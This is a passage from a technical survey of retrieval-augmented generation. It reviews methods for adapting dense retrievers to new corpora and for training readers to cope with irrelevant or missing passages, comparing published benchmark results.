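The other half of COCO-DR trains the retriever on pairs of text spans from the target corpus before it learns from MS MARCO. Two spans from the same document form a positive pair, and spans from other documents are the negatives. This step alone raised the average from 44.0 to 45.7, and adding the reweighting raised it to 46.2. On BioASQ, training on the target documents raised the score from 34.1 to 42.4, but BM25 still scored higher, at 46.5.

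*GPL* (Wang, Thakur and colleagues, 2021) compared six ways of pretraining a retriever on the target documents in specialist datasets, and only three improved on a retriever trained on MS MARCO alone. The best was TSDAE, which deletes 60% of the words in a text, encodes the rest as one vector and trains a decoder to reconstruct the original. It raised the average score from 45.2 to 49.2. The same procedure on MS MARCO text gave 44.4, so the gain came from the target documents and not from the extra training.

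#### Synthetic queries, step by step

Documents alone don't show a retriever what people might ask about them. GPL (generative pseudo labelling) fills this gap with machine-written queries:

1. A small language model trained on MS MARCO reads each target passage and writes several queries that the passage might answer. The experiments used about 250,000 queries per corpus.
2. Two existing dense retrievers each find 50 passages similar to the query, which serve as hard negatives.
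3. A cross-encoder, the slower kind of model that reads a query and passage together, scores the query with its own passage p⁺ and with a negative p⁻. The difference between the scores is the margin δ.
4. The retriever learns to reproduce these margins. Over a batch of M examples, its loss is

$$L=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(\hat{\delta}_i-\delta_i\right)^2,\qquad \hat{\delta}_i=\text{sim}(q_i,p_i^{+})-\text{sim}(q_i,p_i^{-})$$

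The margins protect the retriever from bad labels. The generator wrote the query "what is futures contract" from one passage in the financial dataset FiQA, and the cross-encoder scored that passage 10.3. A supposed negative that also defines the term scored 8.2, while one that merely mentions futures contracts scored 0.3. The retriever learns a margin of 2.1 for the first negative and 10.0 for the second. An earlier method, QGen, would have labelled both as wrong.

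The table gives average nDCG@10 on the six datasets:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Retriever trained on MS MARCO | 45.2 |
| BM25 | 48.5 |
| QGen | 48.8 |
| QGen with hard negatives | 46.3 |
| GPL | 51.5 |
| TSDAE, then GPL | 52.9 |
| BM25, re-ordered by the cross-encoder | 54.7 |
| TSDAE, then GPL, re-ordered by the cross-encoder | 55.1 |

Hard negatives made QGen worse, probably because many of them were unlabelled positives. GPL could use them because of the margins.

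The last two rows show that GPL adds little for an operator who can run the cross-encoder on every search. That operator gets 54.7 without training anything, and adapting the retriever adds only 0.4 points (1.4 without BioASQ, whose labels favour word matching). GPL's main benefit is that it transfers part of the cross-encoder's accuracy to a retriever that needs much less compute.

GPL's query generator and cross-encoder were both trained on MS MARCO, so GPL has no direct way to learn a new standard of relevance. Its results on argument retrieval are mixed. In the scores that Yu and colleagues collected, GPL did worse than BM25 on Touché-2020 (25.5 vs. 36.7) but better on counterargument retrieval in ArguAna (55.7 vs. 41.4).

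#### Larger generators

Later methods replaced GPL's specially trained generator with a large language model that needs only a few examples in its prompt. InPars and Promptagator, both from 2022, took this approach, and *The Wisdom of Many Queries* describes the queries they generated as high-quality and similar to human-written ones. InPars took its examples from MS MARCO, so it needed only documents from the target corpus. Promptagator used up to eight examples from the target task, which let it imitate the kind of query that the task's users write.

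*DRAGON* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) also generates questions that need several documents. It splits the documents into chunks, extracts factual statements and links those that mention the same person or thing. A 72-billion-parameter language model then writes questions from single or linked statements. It also rewords the questions and varies how complete their clues are, because a RAG system that breaks a question into parts often searches with only some of the information.

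On a wiki about the Zelda games, this training raised the retriever Stella's score for the relevance of its top three results from 30.7 to 49.9 on questions with a single source. Stella reached 45.2 when trained without the rewording and 43.3 when trained without the variation in clues. Some of DRAGON's larger gains are less convincing. Before this training, one Snowflake retriever scored 8.7 on questions about the game Hearthstone, while a much smaller model scored 28.1, so a faulty set-up may explain part of the Snowflake retriever's improvement.

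The answers improved less than the retrieval did. With three retrievers in a system that searches once, answer scores rose by 2 to 9 points. In systems that search repeatedly, a few scores fell slightly.

#### Showing the encoder a sample of the corpus

Morris and Rush (2024), in *Contextual Document Embeddings*, adapt the vectors without training on the target corpus. An ordinary encoder can't tell that "NFL", a rare term on the general web, appears almost everywhere in a sports archive. Their encoder also receives a sample of J documents from the corpus:

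$$\phi(d;D)=M_2\left(M_1(d^1),\ldots,M_1(d^J),E(d_1),\ldots,E(d_T)\right)$$

The first network, M₁, turns each sampled document into one vector. The second network, M₂, takes these vectors followed by E(d₁) to E(d_T), the embeddings of the T tokens in the document to be encoded. It encodes queries the same way, using the same sample. The operator runs M₁ on the sample once and stores the results, so adapting to a new corpus adds little work at search time.

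Morris and Rush also change the training batches, which requires nothing from the deployment corpus. They group similar documents and queries, so a batch might consist entirely of sports articles. A term like "NFL" then no longer separates the right passage from the in-batch negatives, and the encoder has to learn finer distinctions. Such batches contain more unlabelled positives, so the method drops any negative that another embedding model scores well above the labelled passage for the query.

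"Contextual Document Embeddings" (Morris and Rush, 2024) changes the usual document encoder in two ways. It groups similar documents into the same training batch, and it adds a context encoder that conditions each embedding on a sample of documents from the target corpus. Both changes improved on ordinary encoders, and the context encoder helped most on small financial and medical datasets. But because every document embedding depends on the sample, replacing the sample later means encoding the whole corpus again.

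Other methods that add context have been less reliable. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) cites a 21-point loss in nDCG@10 on the CovidQA dataset from late chunking, which encodes a whole document before dividing it into passages. This is only indirect evidence about Morris and Rush's encoder, because late chunking takes context from the same document, not from the rest of the corpus.

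### Adding a handful of labelled questions

Dua and colleagues compared training data generated with and without examples from the target domain. For the version without examples, they picked names and other likely answers from the target corpus. They either had a question generator write a question for each answer or blanked out the answer in a sentence to make a fill-in question. For the version with examples, they gave a 540-billion-parameter language model eight examples and had it condense each passage into one sentence. The prompt attributed this sentence to a suitable reader, such as a doctor for PubMed or an engineer for Stack Overflow. They then blanked out a phrase in the sentence to make a question.

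They added the generated questions to the source data and trained a retriever and a reader separately. The retriever columns below show how often the top 100 passages contained the answer, and the reader columns give F1. "No examples" is the better of the two question formats.

| Dataset | Shift | Retriever, source data | No examples | Eight examples | Reader, source data | No examples | Eight examples |
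|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | None | 63.0 | 54.8 | 63.4 | 34.6 | 38.8 | 37.7 |
| BioASQ | Label | 50.4 | 48.0 | 51.4 | 45.4 | 49.4 | 50.6 |
| Quasar-T | Label | 54.8 | 55.6 | 55.5 | 34.9 | 44.7 | 45.9 |
| Quasar-S | Covariate | 50.4 | 68.2 | 71.9 | 10.2 | 21.8 | 34.2 |
| NewsQA | Full | 12.5 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 18.6 | 21.2 | 23.4 |
| CliCR | Full | 23.9 | 24.9 | 29.1 | 6.1 | 10.6 | 19.4 |
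| COLIEE | Not assigned | – | – | – | 46.8 | 62.4 | 61.1 |

(The paper gives two conflicting starting points for the COLIEE retriever, so the table omits it.)

The largest gain in F1 was nearly 16 points without examples, on the legal questions of COLIEE, and 24 points with examples, on Quasar-S. Part of the Quasar-S gain may come from learning the tag-like format of its answers.

The results offer little support for Dua and colleagues' expectation that examples would matter most under full shift. With eight examples, F1 rose by an average of 9.0 points under full shift and 13.4 under label or covariate shift. The gain over data generated without examples was about the same in both groups (5.5 and 4.9 points). The examples helped a lot on CliCR but only a little on NewsQA, although the test had assigned both the same type of shift.

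Data generated without examples was riskier for the retriever. It lowered the score by eight points on SearchQA, which needed no adaptation. Data generated with eight examples didn't lower any retriever's score in the table, but it raised scores substantially only on Quasar-S and NewsQA.

Lyu and colleagues' system, SYNTRA, uses examples to improve the instructions for generating training data. The operator supplies the corpus and typically five queries, each paired with a relevant document. A language model infers what users of this corpus want and what counts as relevant, then writes instructions for generating queries and labelling documents. It tests the instructions on a small sample and revises them based on its critique of the output, usually in at most three rounds. A cheaper model then uses the final instructions to produce the full training set.

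Revising the instructions made a large difference on FiQA. The first trial queries summarised the documents instead of asking what an investor might ask. The first relevance rule also rejected a document explaining why extra mortgage payments would not let a borrower skip later ones, even though it answered the query. On FiQA and the medical dataset NFCorpus, models trained with the unrevised instructions did worse than a model trained on MS MARCO, while those trained with the revised instructions did better.

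Lyu and colleagues report gains on all 23 datasets, including 32% on a set of legal cases and 36% on scientific papers. These gains are relative to a small model trained only on MS MARCO, which is a weak baseline in 2026. For some tasks, the five example pairs came from the evaluation data. They served only as prompts, not as training examples, but they still exposed the system directly to the test's style.

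### Changing the query instead

#### Query expansion

Query expansion may help a retriever that wasn't trained on a corpus's vocabulary. A language model supplies that vocabulary by adding text to the query before the search. HyDE, a popular method, has the model write a hypothetical document that answers the query, on the theory that this document resembles a real answer more closely than the query does.

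Weller and colleagues tested expansion with 24 retrieval models and found that it usually helped weak ones and harmed strong ones. The table shows three models' nDCG@10 without expansion, followed by how much HyDE changed it. MonoT5-3B, which re-orders search results, is the strongest of the three on most of these datasets. Contriever is the version fine-tuned on MS MARCO.

| Test set | DPR | Contriever | MonoT5-3B |
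|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO passages (2019 queries) | 38.4 (+18.8) | 62.3 (+9.3) | 71.7 (−4.0) |
| FiQA (finance) | 14.4 (+3.6) | 29.6 (−0.3) | 45.9 (−14.7) |
| Technical questions | 42.5 (+3.1) | 71.0 (+3.8) | 80.2 (−10.0) |
| Quora (duplicate questions) | 68.4 (−15.4) | 86.7 (−13.8) | 83.9 (−8.2) |
| Tip of My Tongue | 13.4 (+3.0) | 38.3 (−9.4) | 39.5 (−26.8) |

Expansion adds both useful terms and noise to a query. The useful terms help a weak model more than the noise hurts it, but a strong model could already match the original query, so it gains little from the terms and is still hurt by the noise. Weller and colleagues examined 30 cases in which expansion had hurt. Two were labelling errors, and in the other 28 the expansion had introduced irrelevant or misleading terms. For example, expansion added the phrase "Home Equity Line of Credit" to a question about using bitcoins as collateral,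 which pushed an irrelevant document to the top.

They recommend expansion for weak retrievers and for long queries, which expansion tends to shorten. The choice of expansion method still matters for long queries. On Tip of My Tongue, HyDE lowered MonoT5-3B's score by 26.8 points, while a method that draws terms from the top search results raised it by 6.4.

In these tests, every model only re-ordered results that BM25 had already found, mostly the top 100. The main results therefore provide little evidence about whether expansion can find documents that BM25 misses. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and current general-purpose retrievers are stronger. It is therefore safer to assume that expansion will hurt current retrievers until a test on the target corpus shows otherwise.

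#### Optimising the query vector

Sung, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Test-Time Query Representations for Dense Retrieval*, change the query's vector and leave its words alone. Their method, TouR, retrieves the top passages and has a cross-encoder score them. It then moves the query vector towards the passages that the cross-encoder prefers and searches again, for up to three rounds. One version uses the update

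$$q_{t+1}=q_t+\eta\sum_i P_{\text{CE}}(c_i)\,c_i-\eta\sum_i P_{\text{ret}}(c_i)\,c_i$$

Here c_i is the vector of passage i, P_CE and P_ret are the probabilities that the cross-encoder and the retriever give it, and η is the step size. Suppose two passages have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the query vector is (0.85, 0). The retriever then gives them probabilities of about 0.7 and 0.3. If the cross-encoder gives them 0.1 and 0.9 and η is 1, the new query vector is (0.25, 0.6), and the second passage now ranks first.

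Unlike plain re-ranking, TouR can find passages that the original search missed. On EntityQuestions, a set of questions about people, places and things that DPR was not trained on, TouR raised the share of questions with an answer in DPR's top 20 passages from 57.9% to 66.2%. Re-ranking alone raised it to 64.4%.

This was a shift in queries, since the corpus was still Wikipedia. On BEIR, where the corpora change too, TouR averaged 48.1 and re-ranking 47.8, so nearly all of TouR's benefit there comes from the cross-encoder. It beat re-ranking by more than two points on BioASQ and TREC-COVID, however.

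#### Searching with BM25 as well

An operator can also run BM25 beside the dense retriever and merge the two lists, since the two methods tend to miss different passages. Yu and colleagues cite two earlier studies where this improved zero-shot results on BEIR. GPL's results also show that BM25 is useful for finding candidates. When the same cross-encoder re-ordered each method's results, BM25 averaged 54.7 and the unadapted dense retriever averaged 50.7. Combining the lists needs no training, so it is a sensible baseline for the methods above.

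### How realistic must the queries be?

Training on synthetic queries relies on their similarity to what users will ask, which is doubtful for two reasons. The generator writes each query from the passage, as SQuAD's annotators did, so it may reuse the passage's words. Its queries also follow the style of its training data or prompt. When Dua and colleagues used a generator trained on source questions, F1 on NewsQA fell from 18.6 to 12.7, although the fill-in questions raised it.

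Benchmarks can hide this problem. Shen and colleagues built their test independently of the training data, but human annotators wrote its questions from selected chunks of the documents. The test questions may therefore share the generated questions' main weakness, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee real people would ask them.

Synthetic training can work even with unrealistic queries. Wang and colleagues raised the randomness of GPL's query generator until its queries had almost nothing to do with the passages. On FiQA, GPL still beat the unadapted retriever by about three points, while QGen did worse than the unadapted retriever. Much of GPL's benefit must therefore come from the cross-encoder's judgements about target passages, which can be useful even when the query is strange.

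Matching the users' distribution isn't always best. When Dua and colleagues generated questions for BioASQ, they tried several ways of choosing the answers. The retriever did better with answers spread evenly over types such as people and places (50.0%) than with real answers from BioASQ's training set (47.5%), but the reader did better with the real answers.

So the realism of generated queries matters most when the training method treats the generated pairs as correct. SYNTRA's failure with its first instructions fits this, although those instructions also produced bad relevance labels. An operator with a log of real queries, even unlabeled ones, could compare them with the generated queries before training.

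### Costs, side effects and larger retrievers

Most of these methods need only modest computing time. Training GPL for 100,000 steps took 9.6 hours on one V100, an older graphics processor, and 50,000 steps were enough for the best result on a corpus of 528,000 news articles. Producing SYNTRA's data usually took 2 to 11 hours on four consumer graphics cards and about ten minutes of a person's time, not counting revising the instructions or training the model. COCO-DR took about three days on eight processors, but it produced one model for all 18 BEIR datasets, while GPL and SYNTRA train a separate model for each. Re-encoding the corpus afterwards takes more computing time.

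Adapting a retriever to one corpus could make it perform worse elsewhere. The evidence is limited but fairly reassuring for related uses. Shen and colleagues trained three retrievers on the Zelda wiki and tested them on seven other specialist collections, and all three improved on every collection.

This transfer also suggests that part of the gain comes from something other than adapting to a subject. On single-source questions about drugs, training on Zelda gave one Snowflake retriever 78% of the improvement it got from training on the drug documents. For Stella, the figure was 7%. Training on generated questions may teach a weaker retriever general search skills that a better one already has. None of these seven collections resembles ordinary web search, so the test doesn't rule out that training made the retrievers worse at it.

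The alternative to adapting a small retriever is to use a large general one. In 2022, a small adapted model could outperform a much larger general one. The larger version of COCO-DR, which has 335 million parameters and had trained on the target documents, averaged 54.1 on 11 BEIR datasets, compared with 52.8 for an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. General retrievers have since improved a great deal. Qwen3, for example, scores 12.5 points higher than COCO-DR on FEVER and 9.4 points higher on Touché-2020.

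Shen and colleagues' results from 2025 allow a more recent comparison. MedEmbed has only 33 million parameters. The table gives scores on single-source questions:

| Retriever | Hearthstone | Zelda | Drugs.com | Mayo Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedEmbed, unadapted | 20.9 | 27.8 | 55.5 | 53.6 |
| Stella (435 million parameters), unadapted | 20.9 | 30.7 | 62.6 | 49.5 |
| GTE-multilingual-base, unadapted | 25.2 | 36.6 | 50.7 | 56.0 |
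| MedEmbed, adapted | 29.6 | 43.3 | 71.6 | 63.8 |

The adapted MedEmbed beat two larger models, Stella and GTE-multilingual-base, on all four collections and on questions that need several documents. But both larger models are small by current standards.

In 2026, Lyu and colleagues tested a much larger retriever, the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-Embedding-8B. On three tasks without labelled training data, their synthetic data improved it by 1.1%, 1.5% and 4.6%. The smaller BGE-M3 improved by 27.6% on one of these tasks but by only 0.7% and 1.5% on the other two. These results suggest that operators who already use a strong general retriever have less to gain from adaptation. They don't show whether an adapted small model can match the large one, because the gains are relative to each model's own starting score. The case for adapting a small model is strongest when encoding with a large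 one is too expensive or slow, or when the corpus is one of the exceptions on which large general retrievers still do badly.

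## Training the reader for imperfect retrieval

Even an adapted retriever returns some useless passages, so developers also train readers to handle them. They usually train the reader on the range of documents it may receive in deployment. Akimoto and colleagues found that readers become fitted to the mixture of passages they train on, so it makes sense to choose that mixture deliberately.

### Mixing good and bad passages

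In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2-13B with a method called RetRobust. Each training question comes with one passage, which is equally likely to be the top search result, a low-ranked result, or the top result for a different question. The target answer is the same in all three cases, so the model has to use the passage when it helps and ignore it otherwise. For questions that need several facts, the model writes intermediate questions, each with its own passage. The training sets had at most 1,000 questions, and training took less than four hours on one GPU.

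The table gives average scores over three question sets. The training passages came from Google. The last column gives the scores when ColBERTv2, searching the 2018 Wikipedia, replaces Google.

| Passages in training | Top result | Low-ranked result | Random passage | ColBERTv2's top result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2 | 48.1 | 46.0 | 53.9 |
| Top result only | 60.7 | 50.1 | 45.3 | 56.3 |
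| RetRobust | 60.9 | 50.5 | 48.4 | 56.6 |

With random passages, RetRobust scored about as well as a model trained and tested without retrieval (48.7), so the useless text did almost no harm. It beat a model trained only on top results by 3.2 points with random passages, but by at most 0.4 points with passages that a search engine had returned for the question. When the retriever changed, it led by 0.3 points.

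Yoran and colleagues also tested the readers on two question sets not in the training data. RetRobust beat top-result training by 1.4 to 5.2 points on Bamboogle, which has only 120 questions, but had no consistent advantage on Fermi, a set of estimation problems.

Worked examples in a prompt can make a model rely too heavily on retrieved passages, just as training on good passages can. When Llama-2-13B, with no further training, was given random passages on Natural Questions, it scored 28.2 if the examples in its prompt had no passages and 17.2 if each example came with its top search result.

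### Withholding the right passage

Retrieval-augmented fine-tuning (RAFT; Zhang, Patil and colleagues, 2024) trains a reader for one known collection of documents. A chosen share of the training examples include the gold document along with several distractors, and the rest include only distractors. The target output is reasoning that quotes the gold document, followed by the answer.

The target answer stays the same when the gold document is missing, so the reader has to memorise it. Zhang and colleagues intend this, and they test the reader only on the documents it was trained on, where memorised answers remain correct. The best share of training examples with a gold document ranged from 40% to 100% across datasets.

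On questions about the HuggingFace software library, RAFT raised Llama-2-7B's score to 74.0. A reader fine-tuned on the same questions without documents scored 61.1, but only 42.6 when given documents at test time, so its training had left it unable to handle them. RAFT needed the written reasoning to do well, scoring only 59.1 without it. On the similar Torch Hub set, RAFT and the reader trained and tested without documents both scored 84.9, which suggests that the model could answer these questions from memory.

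This recipe is risky for an operator whose corpus changes. It trains the reader to give memorised answers when the retrieved documents don't support them, and those answers go out of date.

### Penalising uneven performance

Two other methods change the training objective. Fang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training*, call theirs RAAT. They build four contexts for every question. One has only a gold passage, and each of the others adds a second passage: a random one, a related one without the answer, or a counterfactual one, which is a correct passage with a wrong answer substituted. If L_max and L_min are the highest and lowest of the reader's four losses, training minimises

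$$L_{\text{RAAT}}=L_{\max}+w\,(L_{\max}-L_{\min})^2$$

with w set to 0.1. (The full objective also trains the model to recognise which kind of context it has received.) Each update therefore concentrates on the context that the reader currently handles worst.

Invariant risk minimisation looks for a model that performs equally well in several environments. Ding and colleagues apply the idea to retrieval by treating each retrieval condition, such as gold documents or noisy search results, as an environment e with an average loss R_e. Their version penalises the variance of these losses:

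$$L_{\text{var}}=\sum_{e=1}^{m}R_e+\beta\,\text{Var}(R_1,\ldots,R_m)$$

Suppose a reader's losses in four contexts are 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.2. The derivative of each objective with respect to a loss is the weight that training puts on reducing that loss. RAAT gives the highest-loss context a weight of 1.16, the lowest-loss context −0.16 and the other two zero. With β at 1, the variance penalty gives the four contexts weights of 0.83, 0.88, 1.08 and 1.23, respectively.

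RAAT's negative weight lets the reader lower the objective by getting worse at its easiest context. The variance penalty has the same effect in this example if β exceeds about 5.7. This may rarely matter when every context contains the gold passage, because learning to find the answer in one context helps in the others. It matters more when some conditions contain no evidence, because a good reader should do better with evidence than without it. Penalizing that difference pushes the reader towards answering from memory or making less use of good documents.

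Fang and colleagues tested RAAT on Llama-2-7B with 3,000 questions. It averaged 82.2 EM over the four kinds of context, compared with 70.9 for RetRobust. Most of this gain came from the data, since ordinary training on all four contexts for every question scored 79.7. The new objective added the other 2.5 points. Removing the penalty from RAAT lowered its score by 0.7 points.

The test has two weaknesses. Every context includes a gold passage, so the test doesn't measure what the reader does when evidence is missing. When two passages give different answers, the text alone usually doesn't show which is correct, yet RAAT scored 82.1 with the counterfactual passage and 83.1 without it. The reader was probably relying on facts learned in training, signs of the substitution or the order of the passages, and none of these is sure to carry over to another corpus.

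*Where Does Robustness Live?* (2026) proposes preparing the reader for imperfect retrieval by finding the neurons that respond to relevant and irrelevant context and training only those.

### Do stronger models need this training?

Ding and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, described earlier, also covered these methods, using the question sets Natural Questions, TriviaQA, WebQuestions and HotpotQA. In most cases, the readers trained with one passage and received five in the test. The table shows average EM. A "random result" is a passage drawn at random from the question's own search results, and an "irrelevant passage" comes from another question's results.

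| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen1.5 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 34.8 | 30.0 | 33.0 |
| Gold passage, other questions dropped | 35.6 | 41.4 | 36.2 | 38.4 |
| Gold passage, or top result if none | 39.3 | 46.0 | 38.7 | 40.8 |
| Irrelevant passage | 39.8 | 45.9 | 38.3 | 39.7 |
| Random result | 41.1 | 48.3 | 39.4 | 40.7 |
| RetRobust | 40.7 | 47.8 | 40.0 | 41.3 |
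| Top result | 41.7 | 49.2 | 39.3 | 41.2 |
| RAAT | 40.6 | 44.3 | – | – |
| Variance penalty | 46.7 | 46.9 | 37.7 | 40.6 |

Training on irrelevant passages raised Llama 3's score by 11 points, out of a maximum gain of 14. Such passages can't teach a reader to extract answers, so most of the benefit of training has little to do with reading. The reader presumably learned the short answer format and some common answers.

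Ding and colleagues conclude that strong models no longer need complex training for robustness. Their argument needs three premises, the last of which they leave unstated:

1. Stronger models are better at ignoring unhelpful passages before any special training.
2. As models get stronger, the choice of training method makes less difference to their accuracy.
3. Accuracy in these tests is a good guide to accuracy in deployment.

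#### Ignoring unhelpful passages

Stronger models do ignore random passages better, but convincing distractors still mislead them. Fang and colleagues measured how many points of EM untrained models lost when a second passage joined the gold one:

| Added passage | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B | ChatGPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.9 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Related, without the answer | 12.1 | 5.2 | 3.6 |
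| Counterfactual | 13.4 | 8.3 | 5.9 |

The larger Llama model removed 84% of the loss from random passages but only 38% of the loss from counterfactual ones. Yoran and colleagues' error analysis suggests why related passages are harder to ignore. When a low-ranked search result led Llama-2-13B to a wrong answer on Natural Questions, the passage contained that answer 77% of the time, compared with 37% for random passages. Because better retrievers make more convincing mistakes, improving the retriever may cancel some of the gain from a stronger reader.

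Newer readers still have trouble with altered documents. Zeng and colleagues reworded correct passages or removed the answer from them, then tested models such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 on these passages and on real search results. To pass, a reader must answer correctly if it knows the answer or the passages contain it, and otherwise say that the information is unavailable. Qwen3-32B passed 47% of the time and GPT-4.1 44%, down from 65% when only the question changed. Llama-3.1-70B did best, at 51%. Zeng and colleagues did not train these readers, so their results don't show whether RetRobust or RAAT would fix this weakness.

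#### The shrinking gap between methods

On Natural Questions, Ding and colleagues report that the relative gap between the best and worst methods, excluding the version that drops questions, fell from 21.87% for Llama 2 to 7.90% for Llama 3. However, the calculation that gives 7.90% for Llama 3 gives 17.6% for Llama 2 when applied to the published scores. In EM points, the gap fell from 6.4 to 3.3.

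Much of this drop comes from the complex objectives. RAAT was the best method for Llama 2 on this dataset but fell behind plain training on top results for Llama 3. The choice of documents mattered about as much for Llama 3 as for Llama 2. The spread among top results, random results, gold passages and RetRobust was 3.7 points for Llama 2, 3.0 for Llama 3 and 2.3 for Llama-3-70B. For the Qwen2.5 models, it was about one point at every size from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, so the model family seems to matter as well as the model's strength.

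The large gains on WebQuestions also deserve caution, because the test has only 278 questions. The variance penalty's lead over top-result training with Llama 2 depends heavily on that dataset. The lead was 12 points on WebQuestions and averaged 2.7 points on the other three datasets.

The results support a narrower conclusion than Ding and colleagues drew. For the newer models they tested, RAAT and the variance penalty had no advantage over training on ordinary search results. Training on top results is a good default, and developers should keep the questions for which retrieval failed, although part of the harm from discarding them may come from the smaller training set.

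#### From the test to deployment

The main experiments used Contriever and the 2018 Wikipedia in both training and testing, so they measure a reader's robustness to noise from the retriever and corpus it was trained with, but not its performance on a new corpus.

In one test, Ding and colleagues did change the questions, training readers on HotpotQA and testing them on the other three sets. On Natural Questions, Llama 3 scored between 33.8 and 34.3 with every training method, again leaving out the version that drops questions. This fits their claim that simple methods generalise as well as complex ones. But the untrained model scored 30.0, and training on Natural Questions itself gave 41.1 to 44.4, so most of the benefit of training disappeared when the questions changed. None of these studies trained readers with each method and then tested them on a different kind of document. The strongest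 models in the comparison also date from 2024 and are well behind those of late 2026.

### Declining to answer

RetRobust and RAFT train the reader to give the reference answer even when the retrieved passages don't contain it. If the reader can't produce the answer from its own parameters either, this trains it to guess. Yoran and colleagues tried to limit the problem by removing Natural Questions items that a large GPT-3 model couldn't answer without retrieval, but the smaller Llama-2-13B may still be unable to answer some of the remaining questions.

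A reader can instead decline to answer when the context is insufficient, meaning that the passages lack the necessary information. Even a relevant passage may be insufficient; for example, an article about the Irish Sea may not give the sea's depth.

Whether declining is worthwhile depends on the cost of an error. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, declining is worth 0 and a wrong answer costs c. If the chance of being right is p, answering has an expected value of p − c(1 − p), so the reader should answer only when

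$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a wrong answer loses as many points as a correct one gains, the reader should answer only when its chance of being correct is above 50%, and if a wrong answer loses four times as many, the threshold rises to 80%. Exact match doesn't penalize wrong answers, so guessing never lowers a reader's score, and the comparisons above can't show whether training made readers better at declining to answer.

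*SelfAug* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5 models on CRAG, a benchmark that does penalise errors and is unrelated to *C-RAG*. CRAG scores correct answers as 1, missing answers as 0 and wrong answers as −1, and some of its questions can't be answered. Before fine-tuning, the models scored between −46.8 and −13.1 on a scale from −100 to 100, so they gave more wrong answers than right ones. Larger models did not reliably score higher, since the 32-billion-parameter model scored −40.9 and the 7-billion one −13.1. After fine-tuning on CRAG, scores rose with size, from 6.4 for the smallest model to 19.9 for the 72-billion one.

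The 72-billion-parameter model gained 40 points, more than the 7-billion-parameter one, which is a good reason not to abandon reader training for larger models. But the training and test questions both came from CRAG, so the models may have learned which kinds of CRAG question to decline rather than how to judge whether unfamiliar documents are sufficient.

Another option is to check the passages with a separate model. Yoran and colleagues had the reader answer twice, with and without the retrieved passage. A small model judged whether the passage supported the answer given with it, and if it didn't, the system used the answer from memory. An operator could instead have the system decline to answer. The check protected the reader from random passages but was too strict. On one set of multi-step questions, retrieval raised the untrained reader's score from 32.0 to 56.0, and adding the check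 cut it to 39.9. In a sample of cases where the check had rejected helpful passages, it was wrong about half the time. In many of the others, the passage supported only part of the answer and the reader supplied the rest from memory.

The reader's confidence, measured as the average probability of the words in its answer, is an easier signal to obtain. On HotpotQA, Ding and colleagues found that Llama 3's confidence averaged 97.5% for correct answers and 91.3% for wrong ones. Training on random results widened the difference from 6 points to 13, and the variance penalty widened it to 15. So even if these methods add little accuracy, they may make it easier to identify doubtful answers. But the averages don't show how much the two groups overlap, and a threshold chosen on one dataset may fail on another, as Kotte found for models without retrieval.

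Operators also need to decide whether the reader may answer from memory when the documents are insufficient. Zeng and colleagues accept a correct answer from memory, but a company that uses retrieval because its policies keep changing may prefer the reader to decline to answer.

### What the training can cost

Training against bad passages can make a reader neglect good ones, as in Akimoto and colleagues' experiments. RetRobust showed little sign of this. On Natural Questions, when given the top search result, it scored 0.6 points lower than a reader trained on top results alone, which is within the variation between runs. RAAT's results are more worrying, since with Llama 3 it averaged 44.3, lower than even a reader trained on irrelevant passages. Ding and colleagues suspect that the extra constraint interferes with learning from clean, relevant documents. The negative weight in RAAT's objective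 could have that effect, but they did not test their explanation.

Fine-tuning can also damage skills unrelated to retrieval. Huang and colleagues measured this with IFEval, a test of following instructions. The table shows accuracy before and after fine-tuning Qwen2.5 models on CRAG:

| Parameters | Original | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with SelfAug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 61.4 | 49.5 | 57.9 |
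| 7 billion | 71.9 | 48.8 | 62.1 |
| 14 billion | 79.7 | 45.8 | 67.5 |
| 32 billion | 77.5 | 60.8 | 75.6 |
| 72 billion | 83.7 | 52.9 | 62.9 |

The 7-billion-parameter model lost little general knowledge, as its score on the MMLU exam questions fell only from 74.2 to 73.7. But training with longer retrieved contexts made the loss of instruction-following worse. Accuracy on IFEval was 58.2 after training with contexts of about 2,000 tokens and 50.3 after training with 8,000. A developer who trains with many passages to reduce the model's reliance on memory may therefore also weaken its ability to follow instructions.

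SelfAug reduces the damage by keeping the fine-tuned model close to the original. A language model predicts each token of its prompt as well as its answer. If p_ft(x) and p_o(x) are the predictions of the fine-tuned and original models over the prompt x, training minimises

$$L=L_{\text{answer}}+\alpha\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{ft}}(x)\,\|\,p_{\text{o}}(x)\big)$$

The first term is the usual loss on the answer, D_KL measures how far the two sets of predictions differ, and α is usually 0.5. The constraint covers only the prompt, so the model can still learn new answers. SelfAug also slightly raised the CRAG score at every size. *RAFT* (2026), a method for general domain fine-tuning unrelated to Zhang and colleagues' recipe of the same name, also uses the original model as a reference. It improved IFEval scores by an average of 10.2% over ordinary fine-tuning.

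Training a reader on one retrieval task can hurt its performance on others, which is the more serious result if the reader will face new documents. Training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on CRAG lowered its score on financial documents from 66.1 to 51.6 and on biomedical questions from 66.8 to 59.7. With SelfAug, the scores fell only to 57.3 and 65.0. Changing the training data made a bigger difference than SelfAug on the financial documents. Training on RAG-Instruct without SelfAug left both scores almost unchanged, although the model still gave more wrong answers than right ones on CRAG. The effect also depends on the model, since Llama-3-8B improved in both fields after the same CRAG training.

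## Search agents trained on one search engine and deployed on another

The readers described so far receive whatever passages a retriever returns. A search agent also writes the queries, so training affects how it words them, how often it searches and when it stops to answer. These behaviors may all depend on the search engine used in training. Because training can take hundreds of thousands of searches, developers often train agents on a free local engine and then deploy them on the live web.

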